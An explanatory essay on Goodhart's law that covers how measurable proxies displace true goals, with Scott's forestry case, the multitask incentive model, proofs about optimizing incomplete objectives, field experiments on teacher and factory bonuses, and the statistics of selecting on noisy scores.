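# How measurable goals can displace the behaviour they stand for

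## What a legible goal is and why people use one

People and institutions often care about things that are hard to measure, such as learning, health, good research or a worthwhile conversation. To manage these things, or to show others how they are doing, they pick something countable that usually goes along with them, such as exam marks, waiting times, publications or replies. This often works, but sometimes the countable thing improves while the thing people cared about stays the same or gets worse. Economists and social scientists usually discuss this problem as Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its link to what people want once they use it as a target. The name comes from a remark the British economist Charles Goodhart made about central banks in 1975. Others have since applied the idea to schools, police forces, social media and the training of AI systems.

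The members of a university department, for example, want to do good research, meaning work that is correct, original and useful to others. Judging whether a paper is good takes an expert several hours, and sometimes ten years of hindsight. A dean who has to divide money among twenty departments doesn't have the time to do this, or the expertise in most of their subjects, but can count publications.

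Suppose a university department wants good research, and its dean announces that every lecturer should publish three papers a year. Good research is the *true goal*, the richer outcome or behaviour that people want a measure to represent. The publication count is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that they use in its place. The dean's target is a *legible goal*, one stated so simply that an outsider can measure and compare how well people meet it. The *unmeasured features* of the true goal are whatever the count omits, such as whether the results are right or whether lecturers take time to find errors in colleagues' proofs.

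A lecturer who cuts one study into three thin papers is *gaming* the count, which means raising a score without improving what the score should show. *Displacement* is a wider term that also covers cases without trickery. It happens whenever the proxy takes the place of the true goal, either in what people do, as when the lecturer drops a risky five-year question in favour of safe short ones, or in what they want, as when the lecturer comes to think of a good year as one with four papers.

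### What measures are for

The dean has decent reasons to use measures. In *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard* (2016), an essay for the blog Ribbonfarm, David Manheim argues that measurement replaces intuition, which is fallible, and trust, which is often misplaced. He adds that it lets people handle systems too complex for anyone to understand whole. A boss who feels sure that Sally is the worst manager in the company may find that her division does well and few of her staff leave. A stranger's claim to be the cleverest student in the year is easier to assess with a test score. A large firm or university can hardly run on personal knowledge, because somebody at the centre has to compare units that nobody there knows firsthand.

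Even people who dislike the results concede much of this. The American Interest's *The Costs of Accountability* (2015), an essay critical of the modern enthusiasm for benchmarks, grants that standardized measurement often beats personal experience and expertise, particularly when a practitioner has seen too few cases to judge them well from experience, as with a doctor facing a rare disease. Manheim goes further and writes that the world on the whole seems to have improved wherever metrics spread. This is only an impression, and many other things improved over the same period, so it is weak evidence for metrics. The narrower claim that measurement can correct mistaken intuition is much safer.

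Manheim also sees limits to metrics. The psychologist Gary Klein found that firefighters make many excellent decisions without any. Using a number doesn't remove the need for trust either, since somebody has to collect the data, and a person with a stake in the result may fudge it. The common way round this, which Manheim calls mediocre, is to choose measures that are easy to verify over measures that are useful. A dean can check a publication list in minutes, and nobody will argue about whether an item on it exists, but these advantages have nothing to do with how well the list reflects good research.

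A number's effect also depends on how people use it. Manheim notes that schools care about test scores because the scores indicate learning, and that a score is only a measure until somebody makes it a condition of graduating. Bond ratings were likewise only estimates of default risk until regulators used them to decide how much capital a bank must hold. A publication count changes very little when it is printed in an annual report, but every lecturer has a reason to raise it once it is part of the promotion rules.

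### Scott's forest

The word *legible*, in this sense, comes from the political scientist James C. Scott. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he argued that officials cannot take in the full complexity of a real forest or village, so they look only at a few features they can count. This lets them survey the whole territory from an office. Scott's model case is the scientific forestry that developed in Prussia and Saxony between about 1765 and 1800.

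On Scott's only slightly exaggerated account, the crown was interested in one number about its forests, the revenue that each year's timber would bring. That number left out leaves for fodder, fruit, twigs for bedding, bark for medicine and sap for resin, as well as the grazing and charcoal making that went on among the trees. Late in the eighteenth century, officials began to fear a shortage of wood and wanted a more exact figure. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann had assistants walk side by side across a carefully surveyed plot, carrying boxes of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and tag every tree with the matching nail. Each assistant started with a known number of nails, so subtracting the leftovers gave a complete inventory. Mathematicians then calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree (*Normalbaum*) of each size contained. With the resulting tables and a few field checks,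 a forester could closely estimate the yield of an entire forest.

After measuring the forest, the foresters began to grow one that suited their tables. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. For much of the nineteenth century they planted mainly Norway spruce, which is hardy, grows fast and yields valuable wood. Unskilled crews could look after such a forest by following a few written rules, and merchants liked the uniform logs.

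The first crop was a great success, and the success lasted a long time because a crop of trees might take eighty years to mature. It reversed the decline in the domestic wood supply and raised the return on the land. Foresters in France, Britain's colonies and the United States took up the German model. Problems with the timber appeared only after foresters had planted the second crop. Scott quotes an estimate that two or three generations of pure spruce reduced production by 20 to 30 percent. He argues that the first spruces had lived off soil built up by the old mixed forest, while clearing dead wood and undergrowth removed the litter, insects and birds that would have renewed it. Pests that specialize in spruce multiplied, and storms felled the even-aged stands more easily. Germans coined the word *Waldsterben*, forest death, for the worst cases. Foresters tried to make up for what was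 missing by putting up nesting boxes for owls and woodpeckers and raising ant colonies, which schoolchildren tended.

The peasants lost their grazing, food, raw materials and medicines as soon as spruces replaced the old woods. The crown's figures could not show that loss, but the crown had never been trying to provide those things; the peasants had a different goal. The later loss was of timber, which the foresters wanted and counted. Their declared aim was to "deliver the greatest possible constant volume of wood", but they had tables only for the volume, not for the soil that kept it constant. Nobody cheated, and as far as one can tell the tables were accurate for the trees then standing.

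This is only one case, which Scott tells as a parable, and he says the ecology behind the decline is still not entirely understood. He attacks planners who shut out local knowledge, but he doesn't conclude that states should stop counting, and he writes that he is "emphatically not making a blanket case" against bureaucratic planning. He makes the more general claim that every formal order depends on informal processes that it does not recognize and cannot create by itself. A publication count similarly depends on people who read each other's drafts without pay.

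### Vague goals and strong measures

The Prussian officials knew what they wanted, but most people and organizations are less sure. Manheim's second essay, *Overpowered Metrics Eat Underspecified Goals* (Ribbonfarm, September 2016), is about them. By an underspecified goal he means one that people only half know they have. He does not think such goals are bad in themselves. A small company can get along well while working towards something it has yet to define, and a writer often finds out what a piece is about by writing it. The difficulty starts when people add a measure. They tend to choose whatever is easy to count, and the count is precise, constantly available and simple to act on, while the goal is none of these things. Manheim calls the metric overpowered because, when it conflicts with the goal, people have a clearer reason to follow the metric.

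His example is his own use of Twitter. He had never settled what he was using it for, beyond saying things that others found interesting and meeting people he liked talking to, and he drifted towards the figures the site supplied: followers, retweets, views and "engagements". Mostly these agreed with what he wanted. Then he noticed that when he posted a link to his own work, engagement was much higher if he included a screenshot of an interesting passage. When he examined the analytics more closely, he saw that people were clicking on the picture to read it and not going on to the article, so the screenshot had raised engagement but lost him readers. Snarky remarks similarly collected likes and retweets but started few conversations with the people he hoped to talk to.

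This is an anecdote about one account, with no figures, and it would not persuade anybody who doubted the general claim. It is still an unusually clear illustration because so many of the usual causes are absent. No boss had set Manheim a target, and no bonus depended on the result. He was judging himself and had no motive to deceive himself, yet the number still distorted his behaviour. He writes that because he had not specified his goals, his actions drifted towards whatever the site measured.

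Vagueness matters more in an organization, because people whose employer has no clear purpose still have to justify their work, and a rising number is an easy justification. They may rely on it even when they would gladly have served the purpose if someone had explained it to them. For example, a department that has never discussed what makes research good is in a weak position to tell the dean that three papers a year is the wrong target.

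Even a clear measure can fit a team's goal better than it fits the company's. Salespeople have about as clear a measure as anyone, and a company can adjust it for profit to bring it close to what the company wants. Yet Manheim observes that salespeople on commission promise customers features at low prices and leave the engineers to build an inferior product.

### How the law got its wording

Several people had described the problem, more or less independently, about forty years before Manheim wrote. In his 1971 book *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems*, Jerome Ravetz discussed how the skilled people who carry out tasks with complex or subtle goals can serve their own ends at the task's expense, though he did not state a law.

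In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the American psychologist Donald T. Campbell wrote that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ..." and "the more apt … to distort and corrupt the social processes" it exists to monitor. Versions of his idea go back to 1969, but this is the familiar wording. He had presented an earlier version of the paper at Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974. Campbell regarded the two claims as separate laws, one about damage to the number and one about damage to the thing behind it, and he admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. One anecdote compares votes with census returns in Chicago. Voting had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas politicians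 had until recently made little use of the census, so few people had any reason to tamper with it.

Goodhart's law came from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each country chose the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other upheavals could explain some of this, but Goodhart recalls in his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdown seemed most extreme in the measures the banks had picked as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, he proposed Goodhart's law, which holds that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when an authority uses it to control something. He meant it as a humorous throwaway line, based on limited observation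 and no deeper theory. He later told an interviewer, as reported in Radix UK's *Big data*, that he is better known for it than for perhaps hundreds of serious articles.

The sentence most people now quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ...", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her paper on the auditing of British universities. She was adapting Keith Hoskin, who had written a year earlier that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure. Strathern illustrated the point with examination grades. The more everyone expects students to get an upper second, the less that grade distinguishes one student from another. She also objected that the national assessment of research conflated the quality of research with the quality of the department producing it.

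Goodhart's sentence is about a statistical relationship that an authority tries to exploit, while Strathern's rewording covers any target and drops the qualifier "tend to". Even the original is too strong if read as a rule without exceptions. Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* reports a counterexample from the economics writer Noah Smith that where people wash their hands more, there is less communicable disease, and this remained true after governments began to press food workers to wash their hands. Manheim also calls Goodhart's original claim false at least some of the time. It is therefore more useful to ask when and how a relationship breaks.

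Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, remark that people have stretched the term "Goodhart's law" perhaps to the point of ambiguity. It covers at least four processes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. The plainest in the department is a shift of effort, in which lecturers with limited hours take time from teaching, refereeing and slow projects to write papers that count. Selection can also weaken the measure, even if nobody changes their behaviour. A committee that hires the applicant with the longest publication list out of three hundred will get, in part, whoever had the luckiest few years or the most productive co-authors. A third process, gaming, requires people to know the rule, as the lecturer did who made three papers out of one study. Finally, after enough years under the count, people may come to want the score for its own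 sake, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture.

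## How the measured part takes resources from the rest

A lecturer who already works as many hours as she is willing to can meet the dean's target honestly by writing three sound papers, but she has to take the time from work that nobody counts. A department can likewise hire research assistants with money that used to pay for tutors.

### A worker with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) gives the standard account of this shift. The two economists wanted to explain why so many firms pay a fixed wage. The usual theory assumes that a worker has only one task, and it implies that an employer who can measure output should nearly always base pay on it. One of their examples was an American dispute over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills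 on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing well.

Suppose a teacher divides his effort between skills on the test, t₁, and skills that no test covers, t₂. The school values both, but it sees only a test score, which equals t₁ plus some luck. It can therefore offer a fixed wage plus a bonus of α per point, but it cannot pay for t₂. The teacher chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximise his pay minus both the personal cost of the work, C(t₁, t₂), and an allowance for the risk of bad luck.

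The result depends on how work on one kind of teaching affects the effort needed for the other. If both draw on the same time and energy, an extra hour on one makes each further hour on the other more tiring, and economists call the two tasks substitutes. When the school raises α, the teacher puts more into t₁. This makes t₂ more tiring, and since he earns nothing extra for t₂, he does less of it.

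A sensible school will allow for this when it sets the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom work out the best rate as

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of a little more tested and untested teaching. C₁₁ and C₂₂ show how quickly each kind of teaching becomes more tiring as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ shows how quickly untested teaching becomes more tiring as the teacher does more tested teaching. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of untested teaching the school loses for each extra unit of tested teaching. The numerator is therefore the value of the extra tested teaching minus the value of the untested teaching it displaces. The denominator reduces the bonus more when the teacher is more averse to risk (r) or luck has a larger effect on scores (σ²).

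In an invented example, an extra hour on tested skills is worth 3 to the school, an hour on the rest is worth 4, and each extra tested hour displaces half an hour of the rest. The top line is then 3 − 2 = 1, a third of what it would be if the bonus displaced nothing. If an hour on the rest is worth 8, the top line is 3 − 4 = −1, and the school would do best to penalize high scores, although it values the skills on the test. But a teacher can always lower his pupils' scores without effort, so Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that in such a case the best bonus may be zero.

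They reach a starker result by assuming that the teacher finds an hour on either task equally tiring. They also assume that people don't mind working up to a point, say forty hours a week, and need extra pay only beyond it. On a fixed wage, this teacher works forty hours and doesn't care how he divides them, so he does as the school asks. If the school then offers a small bonus for test scores, only the hours he spends on tested skills earn him more, so he moves all forty to the test. If the school cannot do without the other teaching, any such bonus makes the school worse off, even if the teacher is indifferent to risk.

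Holmstrom and Milgrom's formal proof uses the example of a builder remodelling a house. The owner can easily check whether he finishes on time, but cannot measure his courtesy, his attention to detail or the quality of his advice. They observe that home contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and can be very disruptive, while commercial contracts often do. They suggest that commercial clients can specify and check the quality of the work, so the builder cannot save time by doing poor work. More generally, the case for rewarding one activity weakens as the activities competing for the worker's attention become harder to measure.

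Some of the evidence they cite comes from fast food. Chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid at most 10 percent of sales in royalties and kept the remainder, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically got no bonus for sales or profit. In the model, strong rewards for current sales do less harm when they go to a franchisee, who also owns the long-term value of the business and so has a reason to look after it. The pattern fits the model, but it is evidence about the contracts firms write and doesn't show that a manager with a sales bonus would have let the restaurant run down.

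The argument for a fixed wage assumes that a teacher without a bonus still turns up, teaches for forty hours and follows the school's wishes, so it is much weaker where teachers are often absent. The two tasks may also be complements, meaning that doing one makes the other easier. For example, a lecturer who referees papers in her field may write better ones herself. C₁₂ is then negative, the subtraction in the top line becomes an addition, and the school or university should reward the measured task more strongly than it would if the tasks were unrelated.

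### When someone maximizes an incomplete measure

The teacher stops adjusting when another point on the test is no longer worth the effort to him. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when someone instead increases a proxy as far as possible. The paper is about a machine whose designers have given it an incomplete objective, but the mathematics applies equally well to a department that maximizes its publication count.

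The model describes the world as a list of features, such as the number of papers, their originality and the quality of teaching. People want more of each feature, but all of them draw on the same limited resources, and each has a minimum level. True utility, which represents the true goal, depends on all the features, while the proxy depends on only some. An optimizer changes the world bit by bit, within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as it can be.

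Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles, every feature that the proxy omits ends up at its floor. Suppose the process has settled but the originality of papers, which the proxy omits, is still above its floor. The optimizer could reduce originality slightly without lowering the proxy, then raise the proxy by spending the freed resources on more papers. So the proxy was not yet at its maximum, which contradicts the assumption that the process had settled.

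In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers of a content feed care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They put only the first two into the proxy because these are easier to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell calculate that as the system optimizes this proxy, total value rises for a while, levels off and then falls below where it began. The same happens with any other pair of the four. This is *overoptimization*, which means pushing a proxy past the point where doing so starts to harm the true goal.

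But an omitted feature at its floor is not always a loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal". Sven Neth gives a simple case in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). Suppose true utility is x + 2y, where x and y can't be negative and can total at most 5. Somebody who maximizes y alone will set y to 5 and x to 0, its floor, as the theorem implies. This is also the best outcome for true utility, because a unit of y uses the same resources as a unit of x and is worth twice as much.

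Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell separate the harmful cases from the harmless ones with a condition that the philosopher Neth calls Compactness. Ignoring the floors for now, the condition requires that, for every level of true utility, the set of world states that reach at least that level and that the available resources allow is closed and bounded. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually either run out of resources or push true utility below the chosen level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that where Compactness holds, maximizing an incomplete proxy can do any given amount of damage, provided that some omitted feature has a low enough floor.

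### Neth's correction

Neth accepts the theorem about floors but argues that Compactness is the wrong condition to add to it. He uses an example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), where true utility is x + y. Neither feature can fall below zero, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ to at most 20, so each extra unit of a feature uses twice as many resources as the one before. The best feasible point has equal amounts of both, about (3.32, 3.32), for a true utility of 6.64. If people maximize happiness alone because beauty is hard to measure, they end at about (4.25, 0), where true utility is only 4.25.

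Whether this leaves them worse off depends on where they started. If they started from (3, 3), worth 6, they clearly lose. The optimizer could take many routes to the corner. The table follows one that a reasonable person might choose, using up spare resources first and cutting beauty only when none are left.

| Stage | Happiness | Beauty | Resources used (of 20) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
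| Start | 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| Nothing left to spend | 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| Beauty cut to 2 | 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| Beauty cut to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 20 | 5.17 |
| Beauty cut to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

On this route, true utility at first rises with the proxy. It falls below its starting value only after happiness passes 4, when people have collected about four fifths of the total gain in the proxy. Giving up the last two units of beauty adds only a quarter of a unit of happiness.

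Now suppose that people start from (2, 2), which is worth 4. They end at the same corner, worth 4.25, so they gain slightly, though they would have gained much more by stopping at (4, 2), worth 6. Compactness holds whatever the starting point, so it cannot guarantee that people who maximize a proxy will end up worse off than they began. Unlimited damage requires a low floor, and here beauty cannot fall below zero.

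Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. If true utility can never fall below a certain level, every state of the world reaches that level, so the set that Compactness requires to be bounded contains every state that the available resources allow. This set is unbounded, because the condition ignores the floors and having less of a feature always uses fewer resources, so Compactness fails. Yet Neth can rescale x + y in the same example to lie between 0 and 1 without changing which states are better than which. The best point is still (3.32, 3.32), and the proxy still leads to the corner.

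Neth proposes two other conditions. One, Minimal Balance, requires that in any feasible state where true utility is as high as possible, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. When this condition holds, maximizing the proxy cannot lead to the best outcome, because it drives all the omitted features to their floors. The happiness and beauty example meets the condition, since its best point includes plenty of beauty, but the x + 2y example does not.

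If Actual Balance holds, maximizing the proxy does more than fall short of the best possible world. It must eventually leave people worse off than they are now. The condition requires that some omitted feature is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. It holds if today's state is (3, 3), because no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2). Neth also applies the condition to a department that maximizes its publication count. The department might do better overall by publishing more papers of slightly less significance, but no number of papers would make up for a complete lack of significance.

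Both conditions assume much less about true utility than Compactness does. Minimal Balance requires only knowing which states are best. Actual Balance requires a ranking of the states, but not a measure of how much better one is than another.

These conditions are fairly close to the conclusion itself. In the theorem, the omitted features fall to their minimum values, and Actual Balance is the assumption that this would be worse than the present. Someone who doubts that a publication target will harm a department can accept all the mathematics and still deny that the department meets this condition. She might say that its lecturers already do little refereeing, or that university rules protect a decent minimum of teaching.

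The theorem also describes only where the process ends, not its route or speed, so it can't be used to predict when the harm will begin. An optimizer that began at (3, 3) by throwing away all the beauty would do harm from the first step, while on the route in the table the harm comes late. Neth admits that this invites Keynes's remark that "in the long run we are all dead", and replies that it would be foolish to count on dying before the proxy fails. That is a fair reply, but a dean who plans to drop the target in three years cannot learn from the theorem whether three years is too long.

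The model also leaves out uncertainty and strategic behaviour, and events outside the optimizer's control may keep an omitted feature from ever reaching its floor. It deals mainly with proxies that omit part of the true goal, rather than with the separate problem of selection weakening a noisy measure. It also assumes that cutting an omitted feature always frees resources for the counted ones. When tasks are complements, as with the lecturer who learns from refereeing, cutting one may leave less of both.

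### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) report a direct test of the dispute over teachers' pay, in a hundred primary schools in western Kenya that the education ministry had identified as especially needing help. In 1998 a Dutch charity, International Child Support, offered prizes to the teachers at fifty of the schools, chosen at random, and continued the scheme for a second year. The prizes ranged from bed linen and a blanket worth about $26 to a suit worth about $51, which was 21 to 43 percent of a typical monthly salary. All the teachers of grades 4 to 8 in a school won or lost together, according to the school's average mark on the district exams. Pupils who missed an exam were counted as scoring very low, so that teachers would have no reason to encourage weak pupils to leave.

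By the second year, the schools with prizes scored 0.22 standard deviations higher than the others on the formula that decided who won. About two thirds of this gain came from getting more enrolled pupils to sit the exams, which raised participation by 7 percentage points. The rest came from higher marks, which rose by about 0.14 standard deviations on the district exams. That is enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to roughly the 56th percentile, though the estimate is only weakly significant.

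The charity also set its own free exams, which were not tied to the prizes. In the second year these had mostly fill-in-the-blank questions, whereas almost all the district exams were multiple-choice. The prizes had almost no effect on scores in the charity's exams. Headmasters at the prize schools reported more test preparation sessions, and their pupils did better on multiple-choice questions relative to other questions, which suggests they had learned not to leave blanks. Teachers were absent about 20 percent of the time before the scheme and no less often during it. Three quarters of surveyed teachers said they had set more homework because of the prizes, but pupils said they had not.

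This is good evidence that teachers directed their extra effort at what won prizes, but it doesn't show that anything else suffered. Glewwe and colleagues looked for harm to the broader measures, such as the dropout rate and the unlinked exams, and found none, although they would have expected some if the two kinds of effort had been substitutes. One likely reason is that these teachers had time to spare. They held preparation sessions in the evenings, at weekends and in the holidays, so they didn't have to give up lessons. The multitask model predicts a loss only if the rewarded work takes something away from the rest.

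Glewwe and colleagues cannot rule out moderate gains in real learning, and the difference between the effects on the two kinds of exam is not statistically significant. They also cite a randomized trial in India, by Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman, in which bonuses for teachers raised marks both on questions designed to test understanding and in subjects that earned no bonus. Glewwe and colleagues could not tell why the two trials differed, but they suggest that teachers' training may matter, that exam skills may have carried over to other subjects, or that strong rewards for an individual teacher's results may do more for lasting learning than limited prizes shared by a whole school.

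### Bonuses for factory workers in China

The clearest evidence of a trade-off comes from *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2015), by Fuhai Hong, Tanjim Hossain, John List and Migiwa Tanaka. It describes an experiment with 126 workers at five firms in Fujian, China, between 2009 and 2012. The workers did simple jobs such as packing clocks and alarm devices. Managers recorded how much each person produced, but they inspected no more than 5 percent of the goods and did not record who had made the faulty ones. The researchers secretly hired inspectors to check everything and trace each defect to a worker, so they could observe quality while the workers still believed that nobody was keeping track of it.

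Each session took about three days. After a first round at normal pay, a random half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target set about 24 percent above average output. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups then switched, so the researchers could compare how each worker performed with and without the bonus offer.

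The bonus raised output by 16.2 percent and the defect rate by 72.4 percent compared with the encouraging letter. Defects were rare, so the absolute increase was small. Workers made 0.9 percent of all possible mistakes in the first round, 1.2 percent with the encouraging letter and 1.6 percent with the bonus. About a quarter of the hourly records had no defects, so Hong and colleagues had to add a tiny number to every record before taking logarithms, which makes the exact percentage less reliable than the direction of the effect. They report that the result holds when they change the added number and when they use the defect rate without logarithms.

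Nearly all of the effect came from workers whose normal pay was a flat hourly wage. Their output rose by 29.0 percent and their defect rate by 97.0 percent. Workers who already earned a piece rate, a fixed sum for each item, increased their output by only 3.7 percent, with no significant change in defects. In the published version of the study, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) also find a statistically significant loss of quality only among the workers on flat pay. They argue that the piece-rate workers were already producing close to their maximum, so the bonus gave them little reason to change. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't assign the normal pay schemes at random. The two groups worked in different factories on different products, so something else about those factories may explain the contrast.

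These results support Holmstrom and Milgrom's basic prediction that a reward for quantity draws effort away from unrewarded quality. They don't support the extreme version, in which a worker abandons the unmeasured task altogether, because workers with the bonus still avoided more than 98 percent of possible mistakes. Output rose even after the researchers subtracted the defects, so the firms didn't clearly lose by the bonus, but whether it was worthwhile depends on what a defective clock costs them. Each worker had the bonus for only six to eight hours. Quality fell quickly in that time, but nobody knows how much further it would have fallen, so the results are a poor test of the theorem about floors.

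Earlier studies had mostly found little or no trade-off of this kind. Hong and colleagues suspect this was because the people in them knew that someone could see the quality of their work. For example, workers who installed windshields for a piece rate had to replace a badly fitted one at their own expense. In an earlier experiment at one of the same Chinese factories, Hossain and List found that a bonus for quantity did not harm quality in jobs where managers could observe it. Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and Laszlo Sandor paid referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* to send in their reports on time. The reports came in sooner, and the referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their reports to the papers' authors, who did not know their names, became slightly shorter.

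## Why selecting hard on a measure weakens it

The factory workers in Fujian changed how they worked because of a bonus, but selection can weaken a measure even when nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose a university wants to hire an outstanding researcher. It scores the publication records of a thousand people who don't know it is looking, and offers the job to whoever scores highest. Nobody has split a study or neglected teaching to win this job, but the winner, like the applicant with the longest publication list, will probably owe part of the score to luck.

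### Four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant call the university's problem *regressional*. Any imperfect measure reflects both the true goal and some error, so selecting for a high score also selects for a large error. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player.

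In the *extremal* variant, selection takes people outside the range in which they observed the relationship. For example, wind speed varies with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule fitted to readings from low masts could be badly wrong higher up. Demski and Garrabrant liken this to extrapolation, and they consider it harder to foresee than the regressional variant because the relationship can change sharply.

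In the *causal* variant, people who act on a measure change its relationship to the goal. A company that builds many windmills in a windy place may slow the wind enough to make its original readings useless. The *adversarial* variant requires someone else with different goals. The usual example is a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect the money.

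Only the adversarial variant requires a strategic opponent. Selection alone can produce the regressional and extremal variants, and the causal variant requires only that the person using the measure intervene. An opponent can make any of these three worse, but the university's search has none.

### The best of a thousand

Suppose the true quality, G, of the researchers in that search follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The score, M, is G plus an independent error with the same average and variance. Variances of independent quantities add, so M has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula by which the highest of a thousand draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation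 of 1 is about 3.24 on average. The top score should therefore be about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6.

Somebody could score 4.6 through brilliance and ordinary luck, or through ordinary ability and extraordinary luck, but a fair amount of each is much more common. Quality and error have the same distribution here, so each contributes half of the score on average, and the university should expect its new researcher to have a true quality of about 2.3. The best of the thousand has a true quality of about 3.24, so the university gets roughly 71 percent of the quality a perfect measure would have found.

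Eric Neyman's *How much do you believe your results?* (2023), an essay about medical trials, derives the general rule. Let β be the fraction of a score that is real on average, so that the expected quality of someone with score M is β × M. (With normal distributions this relationship is a straight line.) There are two ways to work out the average of G × M. Because M is G plus an unrelated error, the average equals the variance of G. Because the best guess of G is βM, it also equals β times the variance of M. Therefore

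β = Var(G) ÷ Var(M)

The correlation between quality and score, ρ, is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is again Var(G), so

ρ² = Var(G)² ÷ (Var(G) × Var(M)) = Var(G) ÷ Var(M) = β

The expected share of a high score that reflects real improvement is therefore ρ², the square of the correlation between score and quality. In the university's case, ρ is 0.71 and ρ² is 0.5. If the errors had a standard deviation of 3, ρ² would be 0.1, and someone who scored 10 would have an expected quality of only 1.

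The squared correlation applies to raw points. If the university measures both quantities in standard deviations, it should multiply by ρ itself. The winner is then 3.24 standard deviations above average on the score and 0.71 × 3.24, or 2.3, above average in quality. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies the squared rule to choosing the best of many AI models by a benchmark score, and labels the part of the winner's lead that does not reflect quality "pure gaming". That label is misleading, because nobody in this calculation has tried to raise a score.

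The university should still hire the top scorer, who has the highest expected quality. A longer list would also help, since the winner's expected quality rises from about 1.8 with a hundred candidates to 2.3 with a thousand and 3.4 with a million. If the university knows how noisy its scores are, it can halve them to avoid disappointment, but this won't help it find the better researchers whom the scores missed.

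Taking the top scorer can fail when some scores are noisier than others. Neyman imagines a government that has run two thousand trials of health treatments. Half are larger trials whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, and half are smaller trials whose errors have a standard deviation of 3. The treatments in both halves are equally good on average, but nearly all the most impressive results come from the smaller, noisier trials. An official who knows which trials are which can correct for the noise by dividing the noisy results by ten and the precise ones by two. The ten most promising treatments will then almost certainly all come from the precise trials.

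An official who doesn't know which trials are noisy can end up with a worse treatment by choosing one with a higher score. With Neyman's numbers, a treatment that scores 2.5 has an expected quality of about 0.64, while one that scores 4.5 has an expected quality of about 0.52, because a score that high almost certainly came from a noisy trial. Expected quality rises again at still higher scores, because a treatment's expected quality in a noisy trial is about a tenth of its score. If there is no limit to how noisy a trial might be, expected quality may never recover.

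### Heavy tails

Mixing precise and noisy trials makes huge errors more common than they would be under a single bell curve with the same overall spread. Statisticians call the far end of a distribution its tail. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines a tail as *heavy* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x increases. Formally, that chance multiplied by eᵗˣ must grow without limit as x increases, for every positive t.

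Large errors become rare much more slowly under a heavy-tailed distribution than under a bell curve. Of the normal errors that exceed four standard deviations, fewer than one in a hundred also exceed five. In a power law, a common kind of heavy tail, the chance of an error above x might be proportional to x⁻²·⁵. About 57 percent of the errors above 4 are then also above 5, and about 57 percent of those above 4 million are also above 5 million. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is extremely large, whereas two normal quantities would typically both contribute substantially to the total.

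In an invented example, half of a university's candidates are good, with a true value of 1, and half are poor, with a true value of 0. The university interviews everyone who scores above a cutoff. The table shows the percentage of interviewees who are good, for three kinds of error in the score. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the exponential errors have an average of 1. The power-law errors are at least 1, and the chance that one exceeds x is x⁻²·⁵.

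| Bar | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 87 | 73 | 85 |
| 3 | 94 | 73 | 73 |
| 5 | 99 | 73 | 64 |
| 10 | over 99.9 | 73 | 57 |
| 100 | over 99.9 | 73 | 51 |

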